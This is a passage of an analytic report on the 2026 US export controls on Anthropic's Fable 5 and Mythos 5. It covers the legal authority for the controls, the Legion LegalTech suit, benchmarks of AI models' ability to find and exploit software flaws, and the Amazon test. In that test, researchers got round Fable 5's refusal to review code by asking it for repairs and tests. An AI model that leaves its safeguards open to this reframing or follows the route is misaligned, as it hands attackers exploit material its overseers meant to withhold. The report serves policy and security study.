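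The power applies to technologies that the agencies have already identified. On a strict reading, Commerce may send a letter before it has written a full rule, but only after the agencies have identified the technology. There is no public record of them doing so for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The House members' June letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, cites section 4817(b)(2)(B) for the interagency and notice process, although the requirement for public comment is in section 4817(a).

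Kessler answered that is-informed letters need no interagency review. That is probably true of most of them, but they usually rest on other powers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict chip exports to particular customers in China that may be involved in weapons of mass destruction.

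The outcome would depend on what "interim" allows. If Commerce can act without first identifying a technology, it could restrict almost any new product by letter and consult other agencies later or not at all. If "interim" only means that Commerce can act before the final rule, it must still identify a technology first, and the June letter came too early. Lutnick also imposed the requirement "until further notice", according to the text News Times reprinted, and announced no public rule to replace it. The government could answer that he withdrew it after 18 days, which is short even for an interim measure.

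### Whether a military-intelligence risk justifies a worldwide rule

The military-intelligence section of the EAR avoids these procedural problems. Section 744.22(b) expressly allows is-informed letters and does not depend on any process for identifying new technologies. Its main limit is geographic, since the risk must involve military intelligence in a listed country, such as China, Russia or Venezuela.

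The government has a good factual argument that such a risk exists. Anthropic itself had described what the models could do for an attacker, and Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the public record gives some basis for concern about foreign military intelligence.

It also has an argument for a worldwide requirement, which is that a ban limited to users in the listed countries would have been easy to get around. A Chinese intelligence officer could sign up for Fable 5 through a front company in Singapore, or with a stolen Canadian identity and a server in Toronto, and Anthropic said that it could not check nationality in real time. Online accounts are especially open to this kind of diversion.

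This argument is too broad, because a foreign intelligence service can obtain almost anything on general sale through a middleman. If that possibility were enough, BIS could use a section about a few countries to require licenses for trade with all of them. Mayer Brown's lawyers say that no earlier license requirement on these grounds had covered every foreign person regardless of country or end use. The section also refers to "specific" exports. The government could argue that all exports of two named models are specific enough, but the usual letters to chip companies concern particular customers.

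Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he meant. His partial exemption of June 26 makes the reasoning harder to follow, because it covered the approved organizations' foreign employees without treating those from the listed countries differently. The government could defend this as a sensible adjustment, since employers know their staff and can supervise them. But if the concern was unidentified users, BIS could have required licenses only for users in the listed countries and for accounts that Anthropic had not checked.

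Judges would probably defer to officials on how dangerous the models were. They would be less likely to defer on whether a danger from a few countries lets officials require a license for every country, since that depends on what the regulation means.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that sells software to help lawyers draft documents and manage cases, tried to put these questions before a judge. It sued the federal government in Washington, DC, on June 23, 2026, in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225). Anthropic was not a party to the suit. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction, which would have stopped the government from enforcing the order during the case.

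MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and said it needed the model to build and run its product. Legion argued that the order went beyond ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most US sanctions. It also brought a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets general rules for how agencies make decisions and how courts review them.

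The IEEPA claim relied partly on the Berman Amendment, which stops the President from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers are also informational materials. The government could simply reply that Lutnick's letter cited ECRA and the EAR, not IEEPA.

The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act faced a more serious obstacle, because ECRA exempts most decisions made under it from that act, including the act's provisions on court review. A challenger can still argue that an agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution, but courts rarely accept the first argument when a statute limits their review. Legion could therefore have lost even if its reading of "export" was the better one.

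Legion also had to show standing, meaning a concrete injury that the government had caused and that a court could repair. Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*, relaying a Reuters report, says the order cut off Legion's software developers in Canada. This was probably enough, because the letter covered every destination outside the United States, and those developers would have lost access even if Anthropic had kept serving Americans. The California staff's loss of access was less direct, since the government could say that Anthropic had chosen to shut them out. Lutnick's reported reply to Amodei, that taking the models off the market was the point, would have weakened that defense.

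The court never decided these questions. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once its access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). One of them, Diana Shutzer, said that other companies building on American AI still faced the same risk of sudden disruption. The government can make the same legal claims again, and a short order may end before a judge can rule on a company's challenge to it.

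### The earlier control on weights

The Biden administration had chosen a narrower approach in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered a model's weights if the developer had kept them private and had used more than 10^26 operations, or individual steps of arithmetic, to train the model. Open-weight models were exempt, partly because nobody can control the distribution of a file that is already public.

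This approach avoided several problems with the June letter. BIS published the rule, so every developer could compare its training runs with the threshold. The rule applied to files that can move from one holder to another, so BIS did not have to call a prompt an export. A developer could still have sold ordinary access to foreign customers.

For the same reason, it would not have solved the problem officials saw in June, which was misuse through prompts. The threshold was also based on the size of a training run, not on hacking skill or safeguards. It would have treated the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike, although Anthropic offered the two models with very different safeguards.

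BIS never enforced the rule. Exporters had to comply with most of it by May 15, 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, but BIS announced that month that it would replace the rule rather than enforce it. 4E091 was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, although many writers, including Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review, have since described the rule as already rescinded by June 2026. Lutnick did not rely on 4E091.

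A new BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 formally removed 4E091 along with most of the Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. Model weights therefore no longer have their own entry on the control list. Unless another entry covers them, closed weights are now EAR99, so BIS can still require a license for particular exports, including by letter.

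### The November 2026 rule on chips

The November rule controls exports of advanced chips, not the use of AI models. BIS (2026) announced it as a response to "remote access" because it wanted to stop Chinese companies that could not buy the chips from renting time on them in other countries.

The new section 744.24 requires a license to export, reexport or transfer the chips if the supplier knows that they will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies that are based, or whose parent company is based, in China or another listed country. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of the chips' combined power. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that suppliers must find out who a foreign data center's customers are. If the data center will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier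 knew a license was necessary.

A distributor shipping chips to a data center in Norway that rents most of its capacity to a Chinese company would need a license if the rented capacity exceeded the threshold. If an American developer used servers in Virginia to answer a prompt from the same Chinese company, it would export no chips, so section 744.24 would not apply. Because BIS also counts indirect access, a developer that served many Chinese customers from data centers abroad might help bring those data centers over the threshold, but the license would still be for the chips.

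The method BIS chose is some evidence about the June dispute. To restrict remote use of chips, it regulated the physical shipment and made the expected remote use a reason to require a license. It had used a similar method in January 2026, when a rule published in the Federal Register made some chip exports to China conditional on the buyer screening out unauthorized remote users. BIS did not have to claim in either case that logging in to a computer is an export. Some evidence points the other way, because Morrison Foerster says that BIS also made "contestable assertions" in the November rule about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements.

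### A published control on models

Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could instead use 0Y521, a temporary part of the control list. BIS can place an item there when it thinks the item needs controls but no existing entry fits. A letter for the type of item replaces the Y, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. A listing lasts for one year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry.

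BIS has already used this category for AI software. In January 2020, it listed software that uses neural networks to automate the analysis of satellite and aerial images, and required a license for every destination except Canada. A nearly worldwide license requirement for AI software was therefore not new in 2026. The earlier requirement applied to every company whose product had the technical features in BIS's public description.

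For models such as Fable 5, BIS would have to write a technical description that covers dangerous models and no others. It might use scores on tests of hacking ability, for example, though developers would then have an incentive to score just below the threshold. A published description would let developers check their own models before release and make it harder for officials to single out one company, but it would take longer to prepare than a letter. BIS can use both methods, since Just Security notes that is-informed letters often come before broader public restrictions.

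Listing the models would answer the objection that Lutnick had never identified their relevant features, and BIS would not need the military-intelligence section to justify a worldwide requirement. It would not change the meaning of "export". BIS could require a license to transfer a listed model's weights to a company in Germany, but the 2014 cloud opinion would still apply to an employee of that company who used the model through a website. To control that use on firm legal ground, BIS would have to change its remote access rules openly and defend its authority to do so, or wait for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act.

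## The steps from finding a software flaw to exploiting it

The photo viewer with the missing length check can show where defensive and offensive work separate. Suppose an insurance company's claims staff use it to open customers' pictures of damaged cars. A security researcher wants the viewer fixed, and a criminal wants the insurer's customer database.

| Step | Output | Use to a defender | What an attacker still has to do |
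|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The location of a suspicious line that copies the caption | Tells the maker where to look | Find out whether a customer's photo can reach that line |
| Explanation | The cause: a caption over 200 characters overwrites other memory | Lets the maker judge the danger and plan a repair | Make a file that triggers the flaw |
| Repair | A new line that checks the length | Removes the flaw for everyone who installs the update | Work back from the new line to the flaw and find people who have not updated |
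| Test of the repair | A check that fails on the old version and passes on the new one | Confirms the repair and warns the maker if a later change undoes it | Put the test's overlong caption into a photo, if it is not in one already |
| Proof of concept | A photo that crashes the old viewer | Convinces the maker that the flaw is real | Turn the crash into control of the program |
| Reliable exploit | A photo that makes the viewer run the attacker's instructions on most machines | Shows how serious the flaw is and whether alarms go off | Break out of the restricted area in which the viewer runs |
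| Chained exploits | Control of a claims clerk's computer | Shows which protections can fail together | Find the database and reach it |
| Operation inside the network | A copy of the customer database | In an authorized exercise, shows how far an intruder could get | Avoid detection and make money from the data |

At first, the researcher and the criminal both need a copy of the program and the skill to understand it. The maker's staff can read the source code, but an outsider may have only the compiled program unless the software is open source.

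The researcher can stop once the repair works. She might write an exploit to persuade a reluctant vendor that the flaw is dangerous, but she doesn't need one to make a repair such as adding a length check. The criminal still has most of his work ahead after finding the flaw. Every exploit in his chain has to work, and defenders can stop him by repairing any one of the flaws the chain depends on.

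Operating inside the network has little to do with the photo viewer. The criminal would look for saved passwords, work out which machines hold customer records and move between them without setting off alarms. Professional testers do the same with the owner's permission. An intruder who buys a clerk's stolen password can skip all the other steps.

### What tests and patches reveal

A test that fails before a repair and passes after it must use an input that the two versions of the program handle differently. The repair to the photo viewer changed only how it handles captions longer than 200 characters, so a test with short captions would pass on both versions. A working test must therefore include a caption that triggers the flaw, or instructions for making one.

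Researchers use the same comparison to score attacks. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents (models that can run commands and work through a task on their own) on flaws for which companies had paid rewards. An agent could earn credit for finding a flaw if its exploit worked on the current version of a program and failed on a patched one.

Some tests reveal less than a full proof of concept. A programmer can test the viewer's copying routine by passing it 201 characters directly, without making a photo. Someone reading that test would learn which length triggers the flaw, but not how to get such a caption past the rest of the program. The Amazon report also involved tests. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read it, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers turned Fable 5's fixes into scripts for testing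 patches.

A published patch can reveal the flaw even without a test. Anyone can compare the old version of the viewer with the new one, notice the added length check and infer that long captions used to be dangerous. The maker cannot easily prevent this, because users need the update. The criminal then has until the insurer installs the update to exploit the flaw. Security researchers call a known flaw that many users have not yet patched an "N-day", and a flaw that nobody has reported to the maker a "zero-day".

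In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave nine AI models the patches for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. In the basic set-up, every model got the patched code to run in at least 38 cases, which Lee and Brumley regard as mostly a matter of reading the patch. Triggering the flaws was harder. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, triggered five, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing's members in April, triggered 37. Lee and Brumley also cite a study of flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Models produced crashes for 56% of those flaws, though another AI model judged whether they had succeeded.

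### From a crash to control

A crash only stops the photo viewer, but the criminal wants it to follow his instructions. Modern systems make this difficult by placing a program's data at a different location in memory each time it starts, so an attacker cannot know in advance where anything is. They also run risky programs in a sandbox, a restricted area with little access to the rest of the machine. The criminal's exploit would have to determine the memory layout while the viewer was opening the photo, and he would need another exploit to leave the sandbox. The photo should also work the first time, because a clerk whose viewer keeps crashing will call the IT department.

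A strong model can find a flaw and still fail to exploit it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its own tests, describes a 16-year-old flaw that the model found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. A specially made video could crash the program, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn the flaw into a working exploit. The model also found a serious memory flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems separate, but could not produce a working exploit for it. In another case, however, it chained four flaws to break out of both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

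For some flaws, however, the proof of concept is already an attack. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine over the network. An attacker could knock a company's servers offline with a proof of concept that triggers the crash.

Flaws in permission checks are similar. One of the BountyBench flaws was in Lunary, an online service for software developers, and let any user delete another customer's project because the code did not check who owned it. A tester proves the flaw exists by using one test account to delete another's project. An attacker would do the same to a stranger's project. The repair added one condition to a database command, and the obvious way to test it is to try the deletion again. A rule that allowed proofs of concept but banned exploits would not protect Lunary's customers, although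 it would leave someone attacking the photo viewer with a lot of work to do.

### Scores for discovery, repair and exploitation

BountyBench was an early attempt to measure several steps on the same flaws. It tested eight combinations of models and tools from the first half of 2025 on 40 flaws in 25 real software systems. In the discovery task, an agent received the program but no description of the flaw, and had to produce an exploit as proof. In the exploitation task, it also received details of the flaw. In the repair task, it had to remove a known flaw without breaking anything else. The best scores were 12.5% for discovery, 67.5% for exploitation and 90% for repair.

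These scores do not show that exploitation is easier than discovery, because the discovery task also required writing an exploit and gave the agent less information. The set-up also affected whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked better suited to defense or attack. In Anthropic's own coding tool, it repaired 87.5% of the flaws and exploited 57.5%. In a simpler set-up that Zhang and colleagues wrote, with the model's extended reasoning switched on, it repaired 60% and exploited 67.5%.

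The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, did not require competitors to exploit a flaw beyond supplying an input that triggered it. In the final in August 2025, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours on open-source software in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a repair. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 repairs for real flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average.

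The contest shows that automated defense can get from discovery to repair without taking control of anything, but it is much harder to manage without inputs that trigger the flaw. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a study of the contest, that in the semifinal a team could submit a repair only for a flaw it had triggered itself. This disadvantaged systems that were good at repairs but poor at discovery, so in the final the organizers tested each repair against the triggering inputs from every team.

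Three of the finalists also tried repairing flaws that they had not managed to trigger. They limited the number of these repairs and usually submitted them late, because they had no direct evidence that the repairs worked. Even so, DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists three of the 11 repairs to real flaws as made without a triggering input. Banning such inputs would therefore still allow some repairs but remove one of the best ways to check them.

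ExploitBench covers the later steps that the contest left out. The models already had the patch, and Lee and Brumley recorded how far each model got with each flaw. In the following table, a flaw counts toward a stage if the model reached that stage in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Ran the patched code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Gained some control outside it | Ran an attacker's code |
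|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The better public models could trigger more than half of the flaws and make some use of many of them, but they almost never escaped the sandbox. Lee and Brumley doubt that the limit of 300 turns explains this, because the failed runs did not cluster there. GPT-5.5 did use one flaw to run an attacker's code in a separate trial with OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview did so with 18 flaws in the basic set-up, at an average of about $204 per run.

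This barrier did not last long. In September, OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had a perfect score on ExploitBench, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The benchmark uses software flaws that were already public, so Astra may have seen information about them in training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the score fell to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. The 39% score is the better guide to how Astra would handle a new flaw. It is still high for work that almost no public model could do in May, though the two sets of flaws are not directly comparable.

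### The UK institute's simulated network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections to measure the last step. In the exercise, called The Last Ones, an AI agent starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, in which the agent surveys the network, exploits flaws, steals login details and moves from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish.

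Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in three of ten runs in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of that month, AISI published its first result for GPT-5.5, which Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives as two complete runs out of ten.

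In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported higher numbers for both models. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 finished three. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulation, an attack on an industrial control system called Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten runs. With only ten runs each, GPT-5.5's increase from two to three could easily be chance. The increase for Mythos Preview is larger, and AISI tested an improved model.

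The simulated company was an easy target because it had no security staff trying to stop the intruder, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The agent also started with access to the network, so the results do not show that a model could have got from the photo viewer to the clerk's computer. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had gained access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

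AISI's results may understate what the models could do with a bigger budget. AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, and the models were still improving as they approached that limit. A run of that size cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so an attacker could afford many attempts.

In July, AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that one, GLM-5.2, matched Opus 4.6 on short security tasks but only matched the older Opus 4.5 in the simulated networks. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long task.

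### Whether the skills rise together

Carlini and colleagues think the abilities to find, repair and exploit flaws all come from general programming skill. If so, a developer cannot easily build a model that is excellent at defense and poor at attack. They say Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to exploit software, and that the same general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy made it better at both patching and exploiting. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account of the training, but other evidence supports the view that these abilities share a source.

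In the study of the DARPA contest, Zhang and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Code the inputs that triggered the 63 planted flaws. Claude Code, a general programming tool not specialized for security, correctly repaired 33 of the flaws using a model that was several months old.

Models' hacking and general software skills have also grown at similar speeds. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the security tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, it calculated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For general software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit. The similar rates make it less likely that hacking ability comes from a separate source, but they do not prove a common cause, since developers could have been training their models for both kinds of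 work.

The argument for treating attack skills separately is that they have improved unevenly. In March, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, that model produced working exploits 181 times.

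Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored much closer to each other on CyberGym than on ExploitGym. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, without requiring a full exploit. *Section 3*, an online transcription of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview's abilities, gives scores of 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 flaws, each model received information about a flaw and an input that triggered it, and had to turn them into unauthorized code execution. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded with 15 flaws and Mythos Preview with 157.

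OpenAI's models show the same pattern to a lesser degree. CyberMaterial reports that an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, raised its score for reproducing known flaws from 81.8% to 85.6% and its score for exploiting them from about 26% to 39.5%. Part of the difference between these gains comes from the tests, because a model that already reproduces more than 80% of the flaws has little room to improve.

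A small general improvement in a model can also greatly raise its success rate on long attacks. If a model completes each step of a 32-step attack 95% of the time and cannot retry, it will finish the whole attack in about 19% of its runs. At 99% per step, it will finish in about 72%. Someone who looked only at completed attacks would think the model had suddenly gained a new ability, when it had only become a little more reliable at each step. Real agents can retry, and some steps are much harder than others, but a jump in completed attacks still does not require a separate talent for attacking.

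On AISI's expert-level short tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In their first results on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network intrusion, GPT-5.5 completed two runs and Mythos Preview three. Yet in the basic set-up of ExploitBench, Mythos Preview used 18 browser flaws to run an attacker's code, while GPT-5.5 did so with none. A model can apparently be good at moving through a weak network without being able to break a hardened browser. A ban on browser exploits would therefore do little to stop the kind of intrusion that AISI simulated.

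The ability to avoid detection may be even more separate from other attack skills. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate rose from 27% to 59% on multi-stage attacks and from 85% to 100% on short vulnerability research and exploitation tasks, but only from 51% to 52% on tasks that involved evading defenses. This is one comparison between two models from the same company, so it does not show that evasion will continue to lag.

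Greater general skill seems to improve all of these abilities, but some become useful much later than others. Opus 4.6 could help defenders find and fix flaws but was nearly useless for building exploits. Anthropic announced a model without that limitation only about a month after describing the gap.

### Where a boundary could go

Discovery is a poor place to draw the line, because defenders cannot repair a flaw that nobody has found. Drawing it after the proof of concept would leave most repair work unrestricted and make attackers do more work in cases like the photo viewer, but it would do nothing about flaws like Lunary's.

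The benchmarks best support drawing the line between defensive and offensive research at working exploits, and AI companies already use a similar line. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra reached the company's "Critical" level because it can find unknown flaws and exploit them on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's safety classifiers treat requests to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous and requests to build a chain of exploits as harmful.

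People may disagree about whether a model has crossed the line. Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while OpenAI described its targets as well protected. In one of Irregular's tests, Astra ran its own code inside a common browser, but the testers had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which an attacker would normally need another exploit to escape. Whether this counts as exploiting a well-protected system depends on how many of the usual protections must be on.

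An attacker can also divide the work by asking a restricted model for a patch and a test, which it would have good reason to provide, and then having a less restricted model or a skilled friend use them to build the exploit. The models in ExploitGym started from that kind of material. Most of their attempts failed, which suggests that building the exploit still takes substantial work, but the 157 successes show that a model can sometimes do it.

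Operating inside someone else's network is the easiest step to separate from repairing software. A programmer fixing the photo viewer never needs to look for an insurer's passwords or hide from its security staff. Blocking this work would barely affect ordinary developers, but it would greatly hinder professional intrusion testers, because companies hire them to do it.

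## The Amazon report and the disagreement over what it showed

Amazon's researchers worked on the early steps of this process. They had Fable 5 find and repair flaws in code but did not try to break into anyone's network. Amazon does not appear to have published their report, and the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) notes that the company would not confirm the testing. Most of what the public knows comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who received a copy of the report from Anthropic.

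### What the researchers did

Moussouris described the tests in her post for Luta Security. The researchers used open-source code with flaws that already had CVE numbers, and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review this code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they asked it to repair the code instead, it did. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

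A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could therefore use the same process to find flaws. By asking for repairs, the researchers obtained much of the information that Fable 5 had withheld when they asked for a review.

Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw, which Moussouris's post does not mention. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner only that the test scripts "could be turned into proof of concept code". Both may be describing the same script, since a test that fails on unpatched code has to trigger the flaw and so could also be called a demonstration of an exploit. The difference matters because people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the concerns centered on proofs of concept, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

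Anthropic's description also changed. On the night of the order, the company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had identified a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. It did not mention exploit code until later. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris has said exactly how many flaws the technique found. Punto Informatico, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports in *Claude Mythos 5 e Fable 5* that the researchers found flaws in at least four pieces of software.

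According to Moussouris, the report did not discuss any new vulnerabilities in real code. The tests therefore gave nobody a new way into software that people use. They also provide little evidence about the technique's limits. The known flaws and their fixes may have been in Fable 5's training data. The planted flaws could not have been, but a flaw inserted for a test may be easier to spot than one that has survived years of review. The researchers apparently did not test whether the technique works on difficult flaws that nobody has found, which is what an attacker would want to know.

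On June 15, Moussouris wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report. She is well qualified to judge it: she created the Pentagon's first bug bounty program and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. But Anthropic chose her, and nobody outside the dispute can check her summary against the text. The administration reportedly responded by calling her a "radical Democrat". Kahn cites an unnamed source who suggested that her involvement may have worsened relations before the order. No official appears to have publicly identified a mistake in her description of the tests.

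### Anthropic's tests of weaker models

After the order, Anthropic tried to reproduce the results with less capable models. It says that many of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It does not say that every model found all of them.

Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic named eight: Kimi K2.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and its own Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and the three latest versions of Opus at the time (4.6 to 4.8). Haiku 4.5's result is the most informative. This small model could trigger only five of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, so the flaw in the demonstration was probably easy to exploit. Kimi K2.7's result also matters because a US order cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

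These results support Anthropic's claim that the material in the report was ordinary. They are weaker evidence about the technique. A mathematician and a ten-year-old would both get full marks on a page of simple sums without being equally good at mathematics. Fable 5 and Haiku 4.5 may likewise have produced the same demonstration because the task was too easy to reveal a difference between them.

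A more informative test would apply the technique to flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models cannot. If Fable 5 failed to find them, the bypass would be as limited as Anthropic says. If it succeeded, the officials would have been right to worry, even though the examples in Amazon's report were harmless. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not published such a test, the prompts it gave the other models, or the number of attempts they needed.

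No one appears to have published an independent replication of Anthropic's result. The security specialists who signed an open letter against the order named several of the same models, but Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report. They knew from their own work that these models can review code for flaws, which makes Anthropic's result plausible but does not confirm it for the particular flaws Amazon used.

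The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, could have settled much of this disagreement. Its favorable view of Fable 5's safeguards is known only through Anthropic. That view concerns how hard the safeguards are to break, not whether weaker models can match what Amazon obtained. CAISI's silence may not mean that it disagrees with Anthropic. Days after the June 2 executive order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

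### The officials' case

Officials were more concerned about the failed safeguard than about the flaws in the report. At launch, Anthropic wrote that the cyber and biology abilities of Mythos-class models carried a "substantial risk of uplift", meaning that they could help malicious users do more than they already could. It released Fable 5 to the public because it considered the new safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The release therefore depended on the safeguards, and Amazon's researchers got past one of them within days.

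David Sacks said the safeguards separated the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, according to a summary by Tom's Hardware. He added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the administration concluded that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too.

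This argument does not depend on whether Amazon obtained anything dangerous. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws because they were testing a safeguard. A foreign intelligence officer with the same idea would try it on software his targets use and would not tell Anthropic if it worked.

In answer to Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws, because a user who gets past all of its safeguards gains a less capable hacking tool than a user who gets past all of Fable 5's. The government could therefore reasonably require stronger safeguards on Fable 5.

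The officials' public claims about what Amazon had obtained are less convincing. Sources told Axios that the researchers had accessed "portions" of Mythos that posed a national security threat. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so every answer Fable 5 writes itself comes from that model, even an answer to a harmless question. To support their claim, officials would have to point to output that required Mythos's unusual abilities, and they have not done so publicly.

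Officials may have had evidence besides Amazon's report. At least five other companies called them before the order, although Axios does not report what the companies said. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. Anthropic, however, understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

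SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker separately claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards through prompts shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. CyberScoop says both Amazon's claim and a second researcher's alarmed the administration, but does not make clear whether the second was the hacker's.

### The replies from Anthropic and security specialists

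Anthropic accepts that the researchers got around a safeguard. It says it had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and that the technique got past the block on only one of these borderline requests. In its view, the researchers saw routine defensive work and nothing specific to Mythos.

After the order ended, Anthropic published a list of blocked and permitted uses that mostly supports this. Anthropic classifies repairing simple or already identified flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk. But it classifies exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. If the one demonstration in Amazon's report counts as an exploit, Fable 5 did something Anthropic meant to prevent, however easy the exploit was.

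Moussouris objects to calling the technique a bypass. She argues that defenders need a model to repair the flaws in a file, explain why the repairs matter and write tests to check them. In her view, Amazon's prompts worked because they were requests for this kind of help. She wrote that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse at defense.

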